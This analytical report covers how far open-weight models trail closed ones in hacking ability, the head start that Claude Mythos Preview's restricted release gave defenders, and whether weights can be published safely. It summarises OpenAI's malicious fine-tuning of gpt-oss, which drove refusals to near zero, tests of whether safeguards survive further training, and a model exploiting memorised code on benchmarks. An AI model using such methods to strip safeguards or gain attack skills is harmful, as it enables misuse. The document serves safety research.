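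| September 2026 | Epoch AI: furniture assembly | Visual reasoning | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry: GLM-5.3 on the cyber index | Hacking | 6–7 months |

### Why the figures differ

The measured lag depends heavily on the benchmark. In *How far behind are open models?*, the lag on private tests is almost twice the lag on public ones. Public scores can overstate a model's ability because developers can train it on similar problems, and the test's own problems may end up in the training data. CAISI found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which scored 98.6 per cent on a public mathematics test, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, against 60.7 for Opus 4.8 and 78.0 for GPT-5.5. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's coding ability well below that of Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between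 the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Even two tests of hacking can give different pictures of the lag. In Z.ai's own results, as reported by Axios, GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed both at building exploits. A researcher who used only the first test would conclude that there was no lag.

In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to benchmarks in a way that made it somewhat worse at unfamiliar work. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but the private test results for other open models make the suspicion plausible. GLM-5.2 does seem to have been useful in practice, though. Lambert's newsletter article *GLM-5.3* mentions AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release, partly for its speed.

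Private benchmarks can also exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has seen most of its problems, which could raise its own models' scores. The WeirdML team still suspects, though it calls this speculation, that the lag in everyday work is longer than any benchmark shows, because the big closed-model companies get more feedback from business customers.

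GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow hacking tasks, and GLM-5.2 was four months behind. AISI also tested models on simulated company networks. In one, called "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

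The long test looks more like a real attack, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because AISI has only a few networks to run it on, and none has active defenders. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. If planning is the obstacle, an attacker who can plan might get further with GLM-5.2 than the model got alone.

AISI's comparison also gave each model the same amount of text to work with, although the models differ greatly in price. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus, but the extra runs would help only on tasks it sometimes completes.

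How useful a model is also depends on its harness, the software around it. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 outscored Opus 4.5 on their benchmarks, but that Opus was better to use because Anthropic had put more work into its harness. They write that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their composite, yet their staff prefer Fable 5 for daily work. A test that runs every model in the same harness doesn't measure this advantage. Whether an attacker lacks it depends on the harness they can build or download.

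A model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. CAISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months before GLM-5.2 appeared, and on a test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview achieved 57.2 per cent of the possible goals and GLM-5.2 achieved 21.4 per cent. The four-month lag is measured from the models that GLM-5.2 had caught up with, so it does not predict how soon an open model will match Mythos Preview. AISI warns against reading its own results as that kind of prediction.

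### Closed models that the public cannot use

Most of these estimates count from the date a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has it earlier. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the launch of Fable 5. Companies may also never release their strongest models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too short.

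The size of the lag depends heavily on the starting date. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are similar in their ability to build exploits. If they are right, the lag to the release of GLM-5.3's weights was about six and a half months from the end of Mythos's training, between four and five months from when selected defenders got Mythos Preview, and less than three months from the public launch of Fable 5.

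The lead-time argument depends on the second interval, because defenders can't use a model to find flaws until they have access to it. Keeping a model inside the company lengthens the true distance between open and closed models but gives outside defenders no extra time to prepare. The developer could still warn them about what is coming.

Barry places GLM-5.3 further back, six to seven months behind the frontier. That matches it with the frontier of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview was announced. The two estimates may both be right, because Fasano and colleagues looked at whether each model could complete a particular kind of attack, while Barry compared scores on an index. If so, a government worried about that kind of attack should plan for the shorter interval.

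### Whether the gap is closing

In 2025 the WeirdML team found no sign that the gap was narrowing. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on 19 deliberately strange machine-learning tasks that they must solve by writing code. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had matched the advance that came with OpenAI's o1 models. DeepSeek's revised R1 of May 2025 came closer but fell short, and new models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had only caught up with DeepSeek. The team called its conclusion tentative because it had few models to compare.

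By contrast, Cloutier and colleagues found that the same revised R1 closed the gap that o1-preview had opened 8.5 months earlier on their tests, which included competition mathematics and very hard academic questions. DeepSeek had trained R1 on problems with checkable answers, so it may have done better on mathematics than on WeirdML's unfamiliar tasks.

Later results are also mixed. The WeirdML team's follow-up, *How far behind are open models?*, finds that the gap on both public and private tests was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's general figure rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the earlier figure was an average over almost three years, with an error range of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

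*How far behind is open-source AI?* shows how much a single release can change the lag. It puts the peak at nearly ten months, with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Just a month later, R1 brought what the WeirdML team considers the smallest gap. V3 had matched Claude 3 Opus, which was already old, while R1 reproduced a recent advance in reasoning.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI as in the one before. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open developers needed to match the closed model that opened each one. The latest era supports this claim if measured from Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 passed in 4.8 months, but less well if measured from GPT-5.2, which GLM-5.2 passed in 6 months. Three eras are also a very small sample. And matching the first model of an era is easier than matching the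 frontier, because closed developers keep releasing new models. OpenAI and Anthropic together released one every 51 days on average in the latest era, so at that rate they would have released about three more by the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5.

The evidence for a lag of roughly four to seven months in hacking during 2026 is therefore better than the evidence for any trend. Closed models' lead may have grown since some of these measurements. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November, compared with a highest score of about 159 in the May data. Epoch recalculates its scores as it adds results, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the closed frontier rose about 15 points in a little over six months, around twice its earlier pace. Open models would have had to improve just as fast to stay 8 points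 behind.

### What lets open developers catch up

American officials blame distillation. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had built a sophisticated internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. But Uren doubts that distillation is the whole explanation, as do Dean Ball of OpenAI and Lambert, who are on opposite sides of the dispute over open weights. Ball did not think Kimi K3's performance could "be explained away by distillation". Lambert thinks people overstate distillation's effect, and that it is becoming less important as training methods change.

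Ball's opinion deserves particular weight because his employer would benefit if people believed that Chinese rivals had merely copied its work. Lambert has the opposite interest, since he builds open models. Neither denies that distillation happens. Moonshot could have run a large distillation programme and still developed most of K3's ability through its own research.

The dates support Ball. Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, because Anthropic had suspended it for most of June. That left little time to collect its outputs and train on them. Moonshot had longer to learn from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but K3 usually beat both in Moonshot's own tests. A model that only imitates others would not normally outperform them. It could if it combined what it learned from several models or received further training, in which case distillation might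 have helped K3 early on without fully explaining its final performance.

Estimates of computing power suggest that distillation could play a larger role. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. Yet Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computation to train. If the computation needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei has guessed, it would only have about halved between the two releases.

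Training on a stronger model's outputs, better training methods at Moonshot, or tuning to public benchmarks could each explain part of the remaining difference. Tuning to benchmarks would mean that K2.5 was weaker than its score suggests. Epoch also labels its figure for GPT-5 as speculative. The comparison shows that Moonshot probably found some large saving, but it doesn't show what that saving was.

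Open developers can also work out the leaders' methods for themselves. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance, and others identify what changed and reproduce it in their own models. DeepSeek did this with reasoning models in 2025. A shortage of chips slows the work. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China.

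The lag also depends on what capable developers choose to publish. Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. For the period since July 2024, the WeirdML team's analysis gives almost the same result with only Chinese open models as with all open models, so the lag now depends heavily on a few Chinese companies and on whether the Chinese government lets them keep publishing.

### What distillation means for structured access

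If rivals can rebuild much of a model's ability from its answers, the host loses the control over reproduction that Shevlane's theory requires. The problem would get worse as the service became more popular, because rivals could hide their requests among those of more customers.

Suppose a rival would need *R* months to reach a capability by itself, and *D* months to copy it once the closed model is on general sale. If the developer first limits the model to trusted users for *w* months, and none of them passes on its outputs, then:

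*Lead time = the smaller of R and w + D*

If *R* is 10 months and *D* is 4, a developer that sells the model immediately gets a 4-month lead. Limiting it to trusted users for the first 3 months extends the lead to 7. Restricting it for more than 6 months adds nothing, because by then the rival would have matched the model independently. If *R* is also 4, restricting access doesn't extend the lead at all. The numbers are invented and real rivals combine both routes, but the formula shows why the dispute over Kimi K3 matters. If Kratsios is right, a host can lengthen its lead by checking customers more carefully, limiting their queries and blocking attempts at distillation. If Ball and Lambert are right, these measures protect the lead much less, and chip controls or agreements with other developers would do more.

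Open-weight developers may acquire different capabilities by different routes. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations and blocked exploit development on Fable 5, so Z.ai had little opportunity to copy that skill directly from Anthropic's models. But Fasano and colleagues found it in Z.ai's GLM-5.3 five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Z.ai may have developed the skill independently, in which case Anthropic's restrictions prevented copying but gained only a few months. Or Z.ai may have learned from another company's model. GPT-5.5, which showed a similar improvement in AISI's tests, went on sale in April, and Anthropic had no control over who used it.

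## Whether the time gained was used: from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview gave selected defenders a head start of just under five months. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in some tests, in late August. By the lead-time formula, that is long enough to protect just over half of exposed systems if each takes six months on average to fix. The share actually protected depends on how defenders used the time.

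### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to major companies and open-source developers so they could begin securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. It expected that in the long run defenders would use such models more efficiently than attackers, fixing bugs before new code ships. But it warned that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless".

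The restriction kept a new ability scarce. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Mythos Preview greatly advanced AI's ability to exploit flaws and was much better at it than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had put on sale the same month. Early comparisons had obscured the difference because both models scored near the maximum on the benchmarks then in use.

The ability to find flaws was less rare. In June Axios noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and the security company Aisle said its own AI system was beating Mythos in several tests. Others would therefore have found some of Project Glasswing's bugs anyway, though nobody knows how many or how soon.

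The project's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic. But a vulnerability can be exploited until its developer fixes it and users install the fix, and it is much less clear how many of the 10,000 had been fixed and the fixes installed by late August. If all the flaws mattered equally, developers had fixed 60 per cent of them, and 70 per cent of users had installed each fix, the project would have removed 42 per cent of the exposure it uncovered. With the same number of discoveries but only 20 per cent fixed, the figure would be 14 per cent.

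The head start was also shorter for organisations that spent weeks lobbying Anthropic for access. One that joined at the beginning of June had less than three months before GLM-5.3's weights were released. Most of the world's hospitals and small software firms never joined.

Z.ai also searched for flaws, and said when it announced GLM-5.3 that its GLM models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Axios reported that some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and in widely used VMware and Apache projects. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source maintainers' code. So defenders did not depend entirely on Anthropic to find flaws, though Z.ai was also about to make a strong new model available to attackers.

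### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

On 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity yet released. It put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Twelve days later Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview.

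One of their tests was ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that it measures whether a model can develop a complete exploit, or working attack, for a vulnerability the tester supplies, so it does not test whether the model can find the vulnerability. The other test was Anthropic's own and used 100 randomly chosen tasks in binary exploitation, meaning attacks on compiled programs. A model succeeded if it took full control of what the program did next. The hosting company Donweb reports both results in a blog post, *GLM-5.3*.

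Z.ai had already published its own comparison with Mythos 5, a later and stronger model than Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen reported the figures in a news article. In October the security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks against simulated networks.

| Test | What the model had to do | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, run by Anthropic | Build a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 (14%) |
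| Binary exploitation, run by Anthropic | Take full control of a compiled program | 4% of attempts | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: none |
| CyberGym, run by Z.ai | Find security flaws in code and confirm them | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, run by Z.ai | Turn known flaws into exploits | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Timed exploit development, run by Z.ai | Finish as many tasks as possible in two hours, then six | 105, then 130 | Mythos 5: 181, then 247 |
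| Simulated attacks, run by Irregular | Complete an attack with many dependent stages | 3 of 13 scenarios at least once | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 on a similar test |

Anthropic's ExploitBench result is close to a tie, since chance could easily produce a difference of six successes in 410 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the data would fit anything from a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview to a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3. The binary test is even weaker evidence for ranking the two, because with one attempt per task the result would be six successes against four. The test's more informative result is that GLM-5.2, only two months older than GLM-5.3, had no successes.

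Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, much higher than Anthropic's 12 per cent, apparently because Z.ai's method gives credit for partial progress. Z.ai's score is consistent with the earlier test on the same Chrome engine, in which Mythos Preview scored slightly higher and GLM-5.2 less than half as high, though different testers may have set the models up differently. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, as the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* (2026).

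Defenders with access to the newest closed models still had better tools when the weights appeared, though those tools could protect only the systems they were used on. In Z.ai's timed test, GLM-5.3 finished fewer tasks in six hours than Mythos 5 finished in two. The extra four hours raised GLM-5.3's total by 24 per cent and Mythos 5's by 36 per cent, so giving both models more time widened the gap.

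Irregular's results point to the same weakness on long tasks that the UK's AISI had found in GLM-5.2. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes scenarios that drew on real incidents and required a model to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on each other, and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 refused none of them, and its three successes were the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression in Irregular's tests with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

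Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory helped it succeed. A model that remembers the original code can more easily spot what someone changed, but it would not have that advantage with a company's private software. Closed models also reconstruct code from memory, so this weakens the scores as evidence about real attacks more than it affects the ranking.

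Fasano and colleagues ran one exercise closer to real work. In a day, and with less than an hour of an expert's attention, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This is a single case and an expert was involved, but GLM-5.3 could not have found these flaws by remembering known ones, as it might have done on a benchmark.

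GLM-5.3 is also fairly small, so more groups can afford to run it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters, roughly a tenth of Kimi K3's. The head start that Anthropic had arranged was largely over by September for exploit building, but closed models kept a substantial lead in long attacks against whole networks.

### Fixes that attackers can read before users install them

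Three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would make more use of known flaws that organisations had not yet patched, because AI would shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. The danger would therefore grow even if attackers never found a new flaw themselves.

Epoch AI showed on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Because Firefox is open source, anyone can read a fix in the published code before the update reaches users. In one earlier case, an exploit for a publicly listed flaw cost Anthropic's researchers $20.40, according to Donweb.

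A longer head start doesn't solve this problem, because each published fix exposes users again until they get the update. If users get an update ten days after developers publish the fix, and an attacker with a capable model needs two days to build an exploit, users are exposed for eight days. Developers can shorten that period only by shipping updates sooner after the code becomes public or by keeping the fix private until the update is ready, which is awkward for an open-source project.

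It also makes Project Glasswing's record harder to judge. Every flaw that a partner reported should eventually lead to a fix, and attackers can study every fix to open-source software. This mattered less when learning from a fix took attackers weeks of skilled work. Once GLM-5.3 was public, a burst of fixes could increase the danger for people who update slowly while reducing it for everyone else. The partners' discoveries were therefore most useful if users had installed the fixes before late August.

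Lambert used Epoch's work to argue, more reassuringly, that the exploit was one step in a longer process, since it worked only if a Firefox user visited a page the attacker controlled. Browser makers can also update most of their users quickly. But Chmura's prediction covered critical infrastructure as well as browsers, and hospitals, for example, often can't update their older equipment quickly.

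### Forecasts of disaster and a quiet September

Lambert collected some of the April warnings about Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that the consequences could be severe for economies, public safety and national security if such capabilities spread to people who would not use them safely. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos because attackers would be able to exploit previously unknown flaws in almost all software.

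On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert argued that these warnings had been wrong, because GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold of ability that caused the alarm and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. Lambert expected more security incidents in that case, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

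This argument had some merit. Anyone could now download a model with the level of capability that people had made forecasts about, and hospitals and banks had not stopped working. Donweb's review the next day also found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3.

But five or six weeks is a short time. A group that downloads a new model has to learn to use it, choose targets and break in, and victims often discover an intrusion long after it begins. The absence of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is even weaker evidence, because someone who runs the model on private hardware leaves no logs with Z.ai. Investigators may see that an attack was fast or unusually well written without learning which model the attacker used. Lambert acknowledged having much to learn about cybersecurity and thought the real answer would take years.

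The warnings were also about different events. Wiblin warned about criminals getting Mythos in April, before defenders had used it. Anthropic's warning came with a programme meant to reduce the damage. A calm September after months of defensive work is strong evidence against the view that the capability would be catastrophic whenever it spread, but much weaker evidence against the view that it would be catastrophic without preparation.

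### The vulnerability wave of October

Within weeks, developers and researchers disclosed a run of critical vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform where companies store and manage their code. Reports of hacks also increased, and in late October someone on social media named the month "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance then had a major security incident, though Lambert cautioned that the crypto industry is a poor indicator of new harm because it has been losing money to hackers for so long. The Wall Street Journal reported that specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

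On 30 October Lambert wrote that the earlier argument still largely held, "but I'm nervous about it". Lambert expected companies to be forced into an expensive change in how they work with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. The word might seem too mild to readers who had not already expected a difficult period. Lambert also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability but not collapse. In Lambert's view, the chaos that Mowshowitz expected had so far mainly affected those who run large digital products.

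The cause of the wave is unclear. Attackers using open-weight models are an obvious possibility, but the evidence is only circumstantial: the disclosures accelerated less than two months after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, and tests had shown what the model could do. There is a clearer, earlier case of attackers using open tools. In August, before those weights were public, the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. The model in that attack may still have been closed, because an open-source agent can direct a closed model.

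Lambert had pointed out in early October that most publicly known attacks involving AI had been linked to closed models rather than open ones. Part of the reason is that only a host can ban accounts and report on them, so the published cases probably understate the share of attacks involving open weights.

Defenders may have produced much of the wave of disclosures. Lambert's best guess was that more people and money had gone into finding and patching flaws. Project Glasswing and Z.ai had together reported more than 12,000 flaws by August, with an unknown amount of overlap. Flaws are usually kept private until they are fixed, so some that they found in spring or summer could easily have become public in October. If this was the main cause, the rise in disclosures was a sign that software was getting safer.

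These explanations are also connected. A defender reports a flaw, the developer publishes a fix, and an attacker with GLM-5.3 or a closed model builds an exploit before users update. A simple count of vulnerabilities can't separate the defender's disclosure from the attacker's harm. That would take records of who found each flaw, which model they used, and whether attacks began before or after the fix became public. If most attacks began afterwards, that would suggest the delay in updating was the problem. If most began before developers knew of the flaws, attackers were probably finding new ones on their own.

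Public evidence of the total harm is thin. In early December Nick Leiserson, who leads the cybersecurity centre at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, testified before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives. *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (Leiserson, 2026) uses three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage to illustrate the challenges, and asks Congress to help Americans "weather the coming storm". An experienced specialist thus considered the situation serious but expected the worst to come. That is more worrying than the quiet September Lambert described, but still far from the crippled infrastructure that Lambert thought critics of open weights were predicting.

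Almost two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public, people were still finding critical flaws in widely used software. Whatever caused the wave, the head start had not been long enough, or defenders had not used it widely enough, to remove the flaws that AI could help find.

### What would have happened without the delay

Lambert's argument about April depends on treating GLM-5.3's release as a stand-in for an open release of Mythos Preview. The two models are similarly skilled at building exploits, but by late August Glasswing's partners had been searching for flaws for months, and some defenders had moved on to Mythos 5. In April nobody outside Anthropic had a comparable head start. A quiet September fits both the view that this level of hacking skill was never very dangerous and the view that it was dangerous in April but defenders then used the time well. OpenAI's staged release of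 GPT-2 left the same ambiguity.

The October wave doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who favours delay can argue that it would have been worse, and would have come in spring, if attackers had had Mythos Preview from the start. A critic can answer that the delay only postponed it. An open release in April would also have helped the defenders whom Anthropic never admitted to Glasswing, giving them nearly five more months to search their own code. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders. Because there was no open release in April, nobody knows whether the extra defenders would have made up for the extra attackers.

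Comparing Glasswing's partners with other organisations would be of limited help, because Anthropic chose partners whose software was important, and many of them have large security teams. The partners might have suffered fewer successful attacks in October because of their security staff, or more because attackers preferred bigger targets.

Researchers could run a narrower test by giving GLM-5.3 the April versions of the programs that Glasswing's partners examined and counting how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws it finds. Suppose it found 2,000, and developers had fixed 1,500 of those before late August. The delay would then have denied people using GLM-5.3 at most 1,500 flaws. The true number would be lower, because some users of the programs had not installed the fixes and other researchers might have found some of the flaws without Mythos. If GLM-5.3 found almost none of the flaws,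 that would mean the partners had spent the head start on flaws that attackers using it could not have found anyway.

The researchers would have to allow for flaws described in GLM-5.3's training data, because Irregular found that the model relied heavily on memory. They would also need Anthropic and its partners to share detailed records, including those of flaws that developers have not yet fixed.

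## Whether weights can be published safely

Defenders need a head start because a developer can't recall weights after publishing them. A shorter head start would be enough if a model's safeguards survived publication, or if tests before release could show that the model couldn't do serious harm. Either would also remove much of the reason for making models available only through a service. OpenAI relied on pre-release tests when it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

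### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger of a release by measuring how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will train further. So before OpenAI published gpt-oss, they tried to make the larger of its two models as dangerous as they could through further training, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

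OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker who had technical experts and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Using the company's own training methods, they first taught the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and practice at spotting errors in laboratory protocols, and another for hacking, with 264 challenges from security competitions.

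Under OpenAI's internal safety rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so it compared gpt-oss with o3. It also compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which showed how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download.

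In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's three other tests. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned one scored above OpenAI's rough estimate of expert performance. It was still worse than experts at debugging protocols. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than a revised DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

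The hacking version barely improved. Its small gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model succeeded on simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75 per cent of them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, rather than ignorance of hacking.

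OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore judged the marginal risk small and published the weights, though Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a little biological capability.

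Releasing gpt-oss was irreversible, as releasing GPT-3's weights would have been, but OpenAI now thought that tests could justify such a release. This was a significant concession from a company that had championed controlled access, and it gave other developers a method to copy. But OpenAI kept its best models closed, and it justified releasing gpt-oss by arguing that the model couldn't do much harm. It had just shown that an attacker with enough money could remove the model's refusals.

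According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey led by Stephen Casper, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

### How much such tests can prove

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its method. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account.

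METR was satisfied with OpenAI's response to five of its six most urgent recommendations. The exception was a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss was about as capable as o3 in biology, but they can't check how close either model came to the level OpenAI considers dangerous.

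The comparisons could also be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. But they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. They also left out attackers with larger budgets, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result for others to build on.

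Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang would have developers describe the attacker before testing, including their skills, knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would make it clearer which attackers a reassuring result covers, since a funded team may be able to do harm with a model that is safe in the hands of a lone novice.

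Showing that weights are safe to publish gets harder as models improve. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive testing. Anthropic could respond by monitoring a hosted model, but the publisher of an open-weight model would have to accept the risk or withhold the weights.

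Results for one open-weight model are also a poor guide to the next. In July 2026 the American and British AI institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-building tasks, and it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions this as a sign that the alarm about open weights may be exaggerated, since the best closed models, with their safeguards off, ran such code on an average of 20 tasks. Z.ai announced the much stronger GLM-5.3 in August.

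Wallace and colleagues had warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High level. They said safe publication would then need new methods, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for certain tasks.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

One such method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because an attacker can't restore knowledge that a model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea. Several of the researchers work at EleutherAI, which had dismissed OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-3 as security theatre, and others work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

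Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the data. For the others, software searched each document for terms associated with biological threats and flagged any document containing at least two of them. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A less strict version used a small AI classifier to check the flagged documents in the last phase of training and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

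The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and reasoning. Without a list of possible answers, they did no better than chance on questions about biology relevant to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the subject. The filtered models withstood this training for up to 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. Attackers usually need no more than a few hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training.

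Filtering also withstood further training on harmless text better than circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on encyclopaedia text, the filtered ones gained no dangerous knowledge, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. So a company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents may remove such a safeguard by accident.

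But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking impaired the model's use of such material, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if dangerous information is easy to find by searching, a person could find it without the model. That is reasonable for isolated facts, but less reassuring when a model can combine many sources or correct a novice's mistakes.

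The attack they tested was also small. It took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, or roughly $136 at an assumed $4 per chip-hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could spend more than 7,000 times as much. Resisting 10,000 steps is a big improvement on earlier safeguards, but it doesn't show that filtering would stop a well-funded group.

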